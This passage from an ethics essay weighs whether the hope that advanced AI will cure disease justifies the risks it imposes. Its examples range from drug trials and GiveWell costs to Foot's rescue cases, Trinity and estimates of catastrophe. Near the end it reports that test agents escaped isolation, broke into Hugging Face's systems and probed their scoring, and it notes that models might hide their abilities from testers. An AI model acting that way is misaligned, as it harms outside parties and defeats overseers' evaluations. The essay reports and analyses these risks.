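Even on Amodei's schedule, if people kept dying at today's rate and all the cures arrived together 5 to 10 years after the AI was built, between 310 million and 620 million people would die in the meantime. The real number would be lower, since some treatments would come earlier than others. An advocate can correctly reply that these people would have died anyway, and that each day's delay in building the AI adds another day of the deaths it would eventually have prevented. At today's death rate, a day's delay would add at most 170,000 deaths, and it would add that many only if the AI works and ends death from every cause.

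Cures also have to reach people, and Amodei is less confident about this than about the science. He notes that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and that many existing treatments have still not reached everyone who needs them. Some people will refuse treatments they distrust. Advanced AI might help with logistics, but he does not expect its intelligence to remove corruption or weak government.

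### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Amodei's forecast is about AI that could do everything a biologist does. The closest evidence comes from narrower tools, which drug companies already use to choose targets in the body and design molecules that act on them.

New drugs go through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a large group. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reported in October 2026 that around 12 per cent of drug candidates win approval, a rate that has changed little in decades.

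AI-designed drugs seem to do well in phase 1 trials. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), a peer-reviewed 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90 per cent of them succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry average, and about 40 per cent in phase 2, comparable to ordinary drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable comparison, with 45 per cent of drugs from AI-based companies advancing from phase 2 against 29 per cent across the industry.

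These reports give similar success rates for AI drugs, 40 and 45 per cent, so whether AI appears to offer an advantage depends mainly on whether ordinary drugs succeed 40 per cent of the time or 29. Both AI figures come from small samples, and companies may have chosen easier targets than average. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, has a commercial interest in claiming an advantage, yet he told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage development.

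The most advanced AI drug candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported that two phase 3 trials had met their main goals. AJMC (2025) reported that after 16 weeks more than half of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin, and about 30 per cent had completely clear skin. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists a US approval decision for early 2027, and no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval in the United States as of October 2026. People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

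Psoriasis makes life miserable but seldom kills, so zasocitinib shows that such tools can help produce a good medicine, but not that they can save anyone from death. Two other candidates were aimed at fatal diseases. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, which destroys the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau 2026) reports that the drug never got beyond an early trial. Insilico's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. According to the company, AI both found the target and designed the molecule. Doctors gave the first doses in a phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each and measure how fast their lungs decline. City News Service expects it to run until the end of 2029.

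That timetable supports Bostrom's point about delay. Insilico already has the molecule but will still need more than three years to find out whether the drug works. The chemist Michael Levitt, a 2013 Nobel laureate, told an audience in Shanghai that this is difficult because scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients. Some companies are trying to build such models. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates clinical trials on virtual patients, and KSL reports that it correctly predicted the results of five out of six real trials before they were known. Six trials are far too few to show that the method is reliable. Investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, but the consultancy McKinsey found that companies spend it mainly on tasks the technology already does well, such as designing molecules, and much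 less on proving that a drug works.

The poor results from today's tools don't refute Amodei's prediction, which is about what a virtual biologist would do, but they don't support it either. They suggest that an advanced AI's hardest problem would be the trials, where he admits that progress is slowest.

### War

In most years war kills far fewer people than disease. We fear it mainly because of rare, enormous wars. The Second World War killed tens of millions, and a large nuclear war could kill more.

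Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted could advise leaders on the likely consequences of their decisions and help states coordinate to avoid war. Such advice might help. War harms both sides so much that there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting, and one reason they miss it is that each misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Better forecasts might have persuaded some governments that they were about to lose. But governments have good reasons to bluff about their strength, so even a very capable adviser would have to work with misleading information. Many wars also start because neither side trusts the other to keep a promise, and better forecasts would not change that.

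Amodei expects AI to do a great deal for medicine, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour peace. In a conflict AI can help both sides, whereas a disease has no scientists working against a cure. AI could also help dictators by improving propaganda and surveillance. He therefore thinks people will have to work for a good outcome, and proposes that a coalition of democracies try to get ahead. It would secure its own supply of chips, block its rivals' access to them, and use AI to become too strong for anyone to hope to defeat. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

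The obvious problem with this plan is that a rival government expecting to be helpless in five years has a reason to fight now. The faster AI improves, the less time that government has to decide. Bostrom similarly worries that systems approaching human ability could raise the stakes and urgency enough to trigger a major war. He also points out that an international agreement to pause could lead to conflict if countries accused each other of cheating.

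A duty of rescue applies only if the rescue is likely to work, and on present evidence advanced AI doesn't meet that condition for war. It might prevent a war or cause one, and neither Amodei nor Bostrom gives a reason to think prevention is more likely. We would have no duty to throw a swimmer a rope if we couldn't tell whether it would pull him out or drag him under.

### Pandemics and other global catastrophes

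Bostrom says that even without advanced AI, humanity faces a risk of destruction that will probably grow as people develop other powerful technologies, though he does not put a number on it. The risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions is the easiest to estimate, because our species has survived them for roughly 3,000 centuries. If they had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out each century, we would almost certainly not be here. We have no such record for nuclear weapons, which are about 80 years old, or for engineered viruses.

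Even a small risk of this kind deserves attention because so many people would die. As an illustration, a one in a thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would amount to an average of 8 million deaths a year, about an eighth of the number who die now. If the true chance were one in a million, the average would be 8,000, and anyone who cared only about people alive today would do better to work on almost any common disease.

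Bostrom thinks superintelligence could help counter new bioweapons. Vaccines are the most promising route, since a faster vaccine is most valuable in a pandemic. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. If so, testing and approval caused about seven months of the delay, and governments could speed these up without advanced AI.

Bostrom also warns that specialised AI could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners do laboratory work of the sort needed to build a virus from its known genetic sequence.

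The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours each, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The virus they tried to make was a type that gene therapists commonly use as a carrier. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

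Hardly anyone in either group completed the three core tasks. Four people succeeded with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. In growing human cells, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group also got further through the procedures overall, with more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

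The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the researchers had made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory, buy the materials and join the steps together. Participants in both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

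The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. They note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the things that held participants back. The trial also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence of what AI would add for a trained virologist with bad intentions.

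These results make it hard to use the same facts to promise cures from AI and dismiss its dangers. If laboratory work is so slow and fiddly that AI cannot help a beginner make a virus, it will also slow down a scientist making a vaccine. If advanced AI can overcome these obstacles, for instance by directing robots, it could do so for both. The vaccine maker starts with a well-equipped laboratory and many colleagues, but must also run trials and protect billions of people, while an attacker has to do neither.

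### What a billion dollars could do now

Safe methods already used in rich countries could save many of the people who will die this year. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, 87.5 per cent of these deaths, or about 3.8 million a year, would not happen if children there died at the same rate as children in rich countries.

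GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates the cost of saving a life through the four programmes it considers best proven. Its figures, last updated in November 2025, are about $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for mosquito nets (GiveWell 2021). A net costs only about $6 to deliver, but most people who receive one would have survived without it.

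At these prices, a donor with one billion dollars could save between about 182,000 and 286,000 lives, roughly the number of people who now die worldwide in one to two days.

Nobody knows what the same money would achieve if the donor spent it on advanced AI, but we can estimate it under some assumptions. If companies already spend $500 billion a year on developing advanced AI and progress is proportional to spending, another $1 billion would bring the AI forward by one five-hundredth of a year, or about 17 and a half hours. If the AI were certain to end all deaths, this would save about 124,000 people. If it had a one in ten chance of ending half of them, it would save about 6,000 on average.

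| Use of $1 billion | Assumption | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Health programmes | $3,500 per life | 286,000 |
| Health programmes | $5,500 per life | 182,000 |
| Health programmes | $10,000 per life | 100,000 |
| Advanced AI | Certain to end all deaths | 124,000 |
| Advanced AI | One in ten chance of ending half of all deaths | 6,000 |

The AI estimates are generous in that they leave out anyone the AI might kill. They would be ten times higher if companies spent $50 billion a year instead of the assumed $500 billion. Progress may also not be proportional to spending. If a shortage of chips or good ideas were holding AI back, an extra billion dollars might achieve almost nothing, while the same amount spent on a neglected problem might achieve a great deal.

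GiveWell's estimates of the cost per life saved by health programmes are averages for past grants, and its four leading programmes received only about $125 million through it in 2025, an eighth of what our donor wants to spend. GiveWell expects the cost per life to rise, perhaps quickly, if funding grows fast, because it pays for the best opportunities first. In its illustrative example, the first million dollars' worth of nets goes where malaria is worst and saves a life for every $5,000, while the next two million goes to places with less malaria and saves a life for every $8,000. The table therefore includes a cost of $10,000 per life, which is a guess.

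There is some evidence that a large organisation can spend hundreds of millions of dollars well. In 2025 GiveWell directed $427 million to a wide range of programmes, most of them outside its top four, and expects that money to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, even though some of the money went to programmes that mainly aimed at something else. But GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed one billion dollars in 2026, so our donor would have to find further opportunities for another billion.

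These prices are rough estimates based on limited data and educated guesses, and the studies behind them probably describe programmes that ran better than most (GiveWell 2017). When GiveWell checked another organisation's published estimate in 2011, it found errors that made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell's own estimates could also contain mistakes, though it publishes them in detail so that others can look for them.

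Despite these doubts, health programmes are the better choice for someone who wants to be confident of rescuing people with a fixed sum of money. They save people who are in danger now, by methods that have worked before, without putting strangers at risk. In Brassington's terms, an individual who spends her whole rescue budget on mosquito nets has done all she was obliged to do.

### What would be left for advanced AI

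This comparison of ways to spend one more billion is less helpful to a government deciding whether to allow advanced AI at all. The government has to ask what would happen to the people whom public health cannot save. The 3.8 million children make up about 6 per cent of the 62 million people who die each year. Adults die of preventable causes as well, but mosquito nets and vaccines will not save a woman of 90 whose heart is failing, and no safer alternative to advanced AI is available for her.

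Ordinary medicine will probably help some of these people. It eradicated smallpox without AI, and governments could approve good drugs faster. Around the beginning of October 2026, American regulators announced measures to speed up trials. But ordinary medicine has not found a way to stop ageing.

Narrow AI offers a middle course. In *Science* in September 2026, researchers at Stanford described a "virtual biotech" of about 37,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that the agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in under a week. They found that drugs were 48 per cent more likely to reach the market if they targeted genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and switch sharply on and off. The agents also proposed a treatment for lung cancer using only information available before January 2025,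 and a drug company independently arrived at the same broad strategy some months later. The researchers stress that such findings still need laboratory work and human trials. This is a good result for narrow AI, but systems like this one already do part of what Amodei expects of a virtual biologist, and it is hard to say how much further developers could extend them before they became advanced AI.

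Narrow AI also carries some danger. The models that Hong and colleagues tested were not advanced AI, and neither are the specialised systems that Bostrom fears could help people make bioweapons. But a tool that only designs molecules cannot take permanent control of humanity, so relying on narrow AI would avoid the most extreme risk even if other risks remained.

Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough, even an effective treatment for ageing, could come from AI that falls short of general human ability, or from research without AI. He thinks this is more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. He also accepts that such a breakthrough, or even the clear prospect of one, would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, because most people alive today would survive the wait.

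An advocate can object that ageing involves so many diseases that it is the kind of problem that needs a scientist's general intelligence. Amodei makes a similar point when he says he doesn't mean AI as merely a tool for analysing data. But ageing also unfolds over decades, so its trials would take longest, unless scientists find a quick way to tell whether a treatment is working. Amodei hopes that AI will supply better animal and cell models, but narrow AI could work on those too.

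Premise 3 therefore depends mainly on whether narrow AI would be enough. Even if narrow AI could eventually defeat the diseases of old age, an advocate could reply that it would come too late for people who die in the meantime and whom advanced AI, built sooner, might have saved. That reply needs evidence that advanced AI would be much quicker, after allowing for the years that trials take. The evidence so far is mainly Amodei's argument about the rate of discovery.

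## May a rescuer put other people at risk?

Under Premise 4, it is permissible to endanger other people while building advanced AI. Philippa Foot invented a pair of rescue cases that can test this premise, unlike the pond case.

### Foot's two rescues

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot imagines that we are racing in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. In one story, a man is in danger somewhere else, and we have no time to save him as well. Foot thinks we should regretfully leave him to die. In the other story, a man is trapped on the road ahead. He will be all right if we stop, but we can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thinks we may not do that.

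In both stories, going on means that one person dies and five live. Foot explains the difference by the kind of right each man has. The man in danger elsewhere has a right only to our help, and the greater need of the five overrides it. The man on the road has a right to be left alone, and rights of that kind are typically harder to override.

Another of Foot's examples is closer to AI. Suppose we could manufacture a substance that would save many lives, but the process would give off fumes that killed one person. She says we may not make the substance, even though the death would be an unintended side effect. So even if the developers of a dangerous AI mean no harm, that is not enough to justify building it.

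Foot does not think such rights are absolute. She mentions Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification, meaning that we may infringe someone's rights to prevent a much greater harm to others. Some people who agree with Foot about the jeep would drive over the man to save a million. An advocate of AI can similarly argue that 62 million deaths a year justify some danger to third parties. But an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, which is at least as bad as anything the developers hope to prevent, so the danger they create can be the lesser evil only if the catastrophe is unlikely enough.

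### Turning the trolley

Foot considers as an objection the case of a runaway tram heading for five people, which someone can switch to a track where it will kill one. Most people think he may switch it, although the one person would otherwise be safe. Foot replies that switching the tram diverts a fatal sequence already under way rather than starting a new one. By the same reasoning, we may not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may divert a flood to an area where fewer would drown.

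Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, compares a bystander who can turn a trolley away from five people and onto one with a surgeon who could cut up a healthy young man and use his organs to save five patients. She thinks the bystander may act, and everybody she asked said the surgeon may not. Both would kill one person rather than let five die, so if the bystander may act, killing one is not always worse than letting five die.

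In Thomson's explanation, the bystander redirects the threat from the five to one person, and he does it by throwing a switch, which in itself infringes nobody's rights. The surgeon does not redirect a threat, since his patients are dying of organ failure and the young man would die of surgery. Pushing a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley does redirect the threat, but the push itself infringes his rights.

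In one of Thomson's variants, a ceiling is about to fall on five convalescing patients. We can hold it up by working a pump, but the pump will release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson thinks we may not use the pump. But she thinks we may steer lethal fumes towards the sixth patient if they are already drifting towards the five from the building next door.

Thomson admits that it is not clear to her why morality should make an exception for moving a threat, and she later changed her mind about the bystander. Even in 1985 she suspected that the bystander wrongs the man on the track, though she thought he was permitted to do so.

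Advanced AI resembles the pump. An AI catastrophe would be a new danger, not an existing disease redirected towards fewer people, so neither Foot's exception nor Thomson's covers AI developers.

An advocate might answer that the trolley is already moving, because several companies are building advanced AI whatever anyone else does. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) includes two versions of this thought among the companies' likely motives: that somebody else will build it anyway, and that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first. If a careful company really could steer a danger that others had created, it would be in something like the bystander's position. But the companies that reason this way are also adding to the danger. Häggström notes that distrust of DeepMind helped to bring about OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI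 then helped to bring about Anthropic and xAI. This is also no longer an argument about rescue from disease, since a company that builds AI to make AI less dangerous would have the same reason to build it if nobody were ill.

### From certain death to risk

The victims in these stories are certain to die, but nobody knows whether advanced AI would kill anyone. In that respect, building it is more like driving an ambulance fast through a town than driving over a man.

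Suppose that racing an ambulance to hospital raises the patient's chance of surviving by one in 50 and has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. Almost everyone thinks the driver may race. Yet a service that makes 100,000 such journeys can expect to save 2,000 patients and kill one pedestrian. Such deaths do happen. According to KFF, an American health policy organisation, an out-of-control ambulance in Denver ran down Virginia Magalhaes-Rosa, 19, in December 2000 as she tried to outrun it.

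What a person can complain of depends on how likely the rescue is to harm her. When an ambulance sets off, every pedestrian in town faces a tiny extra risk, but none of them can say that the driver has chosen to kill her to save the patient. The ambulance driver can also brake if somebody steps out, whereas the driver in Foot's jeep case can reach the five only by running the man over. But a pedestrian who dies loses as much as the man on the road would have lost. And the manager of a large ambulance service can foresee a death, even though no single driver can.

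Philosophers have struggled to turn this into a principle. An encyclopedia article, *Risk Ethics*, quotes Robert Nozick's question of how small a probability of harm can still violate someone's rights. If every probability counts, you violate your neighbour's rights by making toast, because there is a tiny chance you will burn the building down. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, observes that many of us knowingly put other people at risk by driving to the shops for chocolate. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that the principles that really do avoid adding up harms and benefits work only for "a handful of oddball cases". They would rule out doing anything if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

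One remedy is to discount harm by its probability, so that a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone counts as a hundred-thousandth of a killing. Tenenbaum rejects this in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. He argues that someone who cannot know what she will bring about has different actions open to her from someone who can, so we cannot treat her choice as a scaled-down version of a choice whose outcome is certain. Discounting also blurs the difference between the ambulance service and the jeep, because 100,000 such risks would count as one killing.

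A better approach is to ask what rules we should have. Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) defends a form of contractualism, the view that right conduct follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. In his version, people judge the principles by the risks they face beforehand. A person driving to the shop may ignore her tiny chance of killing someone, but an authority setting traffic rules for thousands of trips may have to count the same risk. If the rules justifiably exempt an ambulance from the speed limit, its driver does nothing wrong by setting out at speed. If he then kills someone through a moment's carelessness, only the carelessness is unjustified.

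Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks the puzzles come from our idea of risk. He distinguishes risk as probability from risk as a matter of what normally happens. If making toast burnt down a block of flats, everyone would look for a special explanation, such as faulty wiring, but a death in a game of Russian roulette would need none. On this approach, it matters how an AI catastrophe would come about. Häggström argues that a superhuman AI may put its own goals ahead of human welfare unless its makers prevent this. If he is right and they have not solved the problem, a catastrophe would be more like the roulette death than the fire, even if it were fairly unlikely.

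Uncertainty does not always make it easier to justify endangering others. Lawlor (2021) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put others at risk, even if we ought to turn the trolley in the trolley problem.

### What the law asks of rescuers

Some legal systems require people to rescue strangers, but not when the rescue would endanger third parties. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms requires everyone to help a person whose life is in peril, unless helping would endanger the helper or a third person, or the helper has another valid reason. The Czech criminal code punishes failing to help someone in danger of death only when the bystander could have helped without danger to himself or others. Article 223-6 of the French penal code punishes failing to help with up to five years in prison,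 but only if the person could have helped without risk to himself or to third parties.

Read literally, the French article excuses anyone whose rescue would put a third party at any risk. None of these provisions could support a legal duty to build a machine that might kill strangers. But they cover only when a rescue is compulsory, not whether someone may attempt a rescue that endangers others. The rules for emergency vehicles address that question in most detail.

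In 1953 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania said that even an ambulance driver with an injured passenger may not drive "pell mell" into heavy traffic. The court reasoned that an attempt to save one patient would not serve humanity if it killed the patient and several other people. Solicitors Journal's *Road traffic accident update* describes a 2014 English case in which a police driver answering an emergency call approached a mini-roundabout at 55 mph in a 30 mph area at night. He failed to see a cyclist who had lights and a high-visibility vest. The judge found him negligent and thought he would have reached the call in good time at the speed limit.

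In the Australian state of Victoria, the police and the ambulance service have agreed that it is never reasonable for a responding ambulance to exceed the speed limit by more than 25 km/h. A magistrate can still decide otherwise in a particular case, and a driver who kills someone may go to prison (Australian Emergency Law, *Victoria Police and Ambulance Victoria MoU determines maximum speed for responding ambulance*, 2019). NAEMSP (2023), the American association of emergency medical physicians, tells crews to keep lights and sirens for real emergencies and to stop using them on the way back to the station.

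Under these rules, a driver may create some danger when a life depends on speed, but only up to a limit that someone else sets, and he is accountable for it afterwards. AI companies that want the public to see them as paramedics have mostly set their own limits. Häggström describes how, under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company tested its models for dangerous abilities and then applied release rules it had written itself.

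### Paying for the flower bed

A rescuer may damage a stranger's property without endangering anyone's life. Wójtowicz, Dominiak and Wysocki (2024), in *A Duty to Rescue and Its Cost*, adapt Singer's example so that the passer-by can reach a drowning man only by trampling someone's flower bed. They assume a duty to rescue and ask who should pay for the flowers.

Some libertarians hold that property rights outweigh everything else. If so, the passer-by must stay off the flower bed, and its owner may use force to keep him off. Aquinas and Pufendorf thought that extreme need suspends property rights, which would mean that the passer-by has infringed nothing and the owner has no claim to a remedy. Wójtowicz and colleagues prefer a middle position, in which the passer-by must cross because the duty to rescue is stronger, but owes the owner compensation because the property right survives. The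 rescued man also owes something to both of them.

Two American cases support them. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a man caught in a violent storm with his wife and two children moored his boat to a private dock, and the court held that the dock's owner had a duty to let him stay. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, decided in 1910, a crew saved their ship by keeping it tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court praised their seamanship but made the ship's owners pay for the damage.

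This answer fits Thomson's view that the bystander wrongs the man on the track, and Lazar's view that even a permissible act can wrong someone and call for an apology or reparation. It suggests that AI companies should compensate the third parties they harm, even where they were right to go ahead. But compensation cannot make a rescue permissible if the rescue kills the person who would be owed it. The owner of the flower bed can buy new flowers, but if a pedestrian dies, only her family can receive the money. After an AI catastrophe there might be no families to compensate, no courts to order payment and no company to pay.

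### The oral polio vaccine

Public health programmes accept some risk of grave harm to third parties. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which a vaccinated child can pass on to other people. This is partly an advantage, because people around the child may become immune too. But in rare cases the virus paralyses the child or someone in close contact with the child, such as a neighbour who never agreed to the risk. The World Health Organization has put the rate at about two to four cases per million births.

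The vaccine can also cause outbreaks. Where few children are immune, the weakened virus can circulate for a year or more and regain its ability to paralyse. In 2023 strains that did so paralysed more than 500 people, while the wild virus paralysed 12.

Vaccination has eliminated nearly all wild poliovirus. Polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year in 1988, when governments launched the campaign to eradicate it, and WHO credits the campaign with sparing about 20 million people from paralysis. If every baby in the world received the oral vaccine, a rate of two to four vaccine-caused cases per million births would mean roughly 260 to 530 cases a year, a tiny fraction of the harm the vaccine has prevented.

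A safer vaccine contains killed virus and cannot cause polio, but it costs more, a trained person has to inject it, and it does less to stop the virus from spreading through the gut. The United States relied on the oral vaccine for decades. After wild polio disappeared there, the oral vaccine was still causing eight to ten cases of paralysis a year, and in 2000 the country switched entirely to the injection. The risk from the oral vaccine had not grown, but there was no longer enough polio in the country to justify the risk.

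If Foot's principle forbade every risk of starting a fatal sequence, it would forbid the oral vaccine, since a vaccinator sometimes starts the sequence that paralyses a stranger. Few people would accept that, so the fact that advanced AI would be a new source of danger doesn't by itself defeat premise 4. But health officials have given billions of doses, so they know roughly how many people the vaccine will paralyse. They can also watch for outbreaks and switch to the other vaccine. AI developers have no such record, and they could not start again after a catastrophe.

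### The Trinity test

The physicists who tested the first nuclear bomb had no record to rely on either. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, had worried that the heat might set off a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. According to Häggström, most of the physicists thought this improbable, but three of them looked into it more closely because so much was at stake.

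In their report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so any burning would die out. At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. They concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely. They ended by saying that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, which made further work "highly desirable".

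The project exploded the bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Häggström treats the report's last sentence as a sign of how much doubt remained, but the report is dated 1946, the year after the test. It is better evidence that its authors still had doubts, perhaps about bigger bombs, than of what the project's leaders had read before the test.

The one numerical limit on record comes from Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that he had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put the chance slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, later insisted there had never been any real chance of that. If Compton used that limit, he was willing to accept up to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of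 2.3 billion people.

The physicists may still have been wrong to take the chance they believed they were taking, even though we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that intentionally imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it can itself wrong them, and even harm them. Trinity also harmed third parties in the ordinary sense. Fallout drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning, and Congress did not extend compensation until 2025 to New Mexicans who later developed certain cancers.

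Compton's physicists had a theory of how the air would lose heat, and they used it to calculate a margin of safety. Häggström points out that OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for further research to characterise such risks. He finds this eerily similar to the ignition report. The two are similar mostly in tone, because OpenAI had no equivalent calculation.

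### How dangerous is advanced AI?

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely. The research group AI Impacts surveyed nearly 2,800 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the average about 14 per cent. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while forecasters with outstanding records gave about 0.4 per cent. Dario Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double digits. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has called it less likely than an asteroid strike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the danger, thinks catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

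These figures are educated guesses about somewhat different outcomes, and nobody can check them, so it is unclear whose estimate should count when we judge a developer. In another paper, Lazar argues that when someone risks killing a person, the relevant probabilities are those that the agent sincerely and sanely believes. On this view, an executive who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and builds anyway does something much worse than one who builds while sincerely thinking it is one in a million. But the belief must also be sane, so the second executive cannot excuse himself with a belief he has kept by refusing to look at the evidence.

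The danger to third parties begins before a company releases a product. Häggström warned in 2025 that companies have to run a model internally to test it, and that this is not safe in itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

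The break-in weakens the assumption that developers can study a dangerous system privately and decide later whether to expose the public to it. It was nothing like an AI catastrophe, though, and a company can be compensated for damage to its computers, as the dock's owner was for his dock. Häggström also objects that testers cannot try every situation that will arise in use, and that a capable model might hide its abilities from them. A company that reports a low risk based on safety tests may therefore have missed the problem.

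### How much risk is tolerable?

Häggström begins by imagining you in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. If the chance were one in 10³⁰, Häggström would not object, because he takes far greater risks whenever he crosses a street. The limit on acceptable risk must lie somewhere between the two, and the same is true of the chance that a new AI model will destroy humanity.

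A limit of one in a million on the chance of killing eight billion people would still allow 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He adds that counting future generations would make the expected loss far larger, but he now considers this an impractical detour when everyone now alive is in danger.

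The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that we would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 per cent. He gave a version of the rescue argument, saying that so many other things threaten humanity that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the risk. Häggström doesn't name his own figure, but says current risk levels are far above it.

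Two per cent is nearly 7,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. It amounts to 160 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in two years and seven months at today's rate. On a simple count of lives, Aaronson's bargain could be a good one if AI soon ended most deaths. At Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, the expected deaths would be between 800 million and two billion, or 13 to 32 years' worth. Someone who only counts lives could still accept that if the cures were good enough, and Bostrom's argument about life expectancy has a similar form. Foot would not let us make her life-saving substance merely because it saved more people than the fumes killed. Anyone who agrees with her will therefore want the benefits to exceed the expected deaths by a wide margin.

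Risks also accumulate. If an AI company may take a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe with one model, it presumably may do the same with the next, and so may its competitors. After 35 independent risks of this size, the chance of at least one catastrophe is just over half. James makes the same point about trips to the shop, but here each model endangers everyone. Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, so a company that applied it separately to each model would be misusing it.

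The risks of successive releases may not be independent, though. The first nuclear explosion showed that bombs of that size do not ignite the air, so a second bomb of that size carried no such risk. If most of the 2 per cent reflects doubt about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, each harmless release should reassure us a little about the next. But this holds only if the next model is much like the last. Companies release new models mainly because they are more capable, and a harmless chatbot is weak evidence about the safety of a system that can outwit its testers.

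Nobody can work out the total risk unless someone adds it up across companies, as a traffic authority does across drivers. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. Health officials can do that for the oral polio vaccine, and they can estimate how many people it will paralyse.

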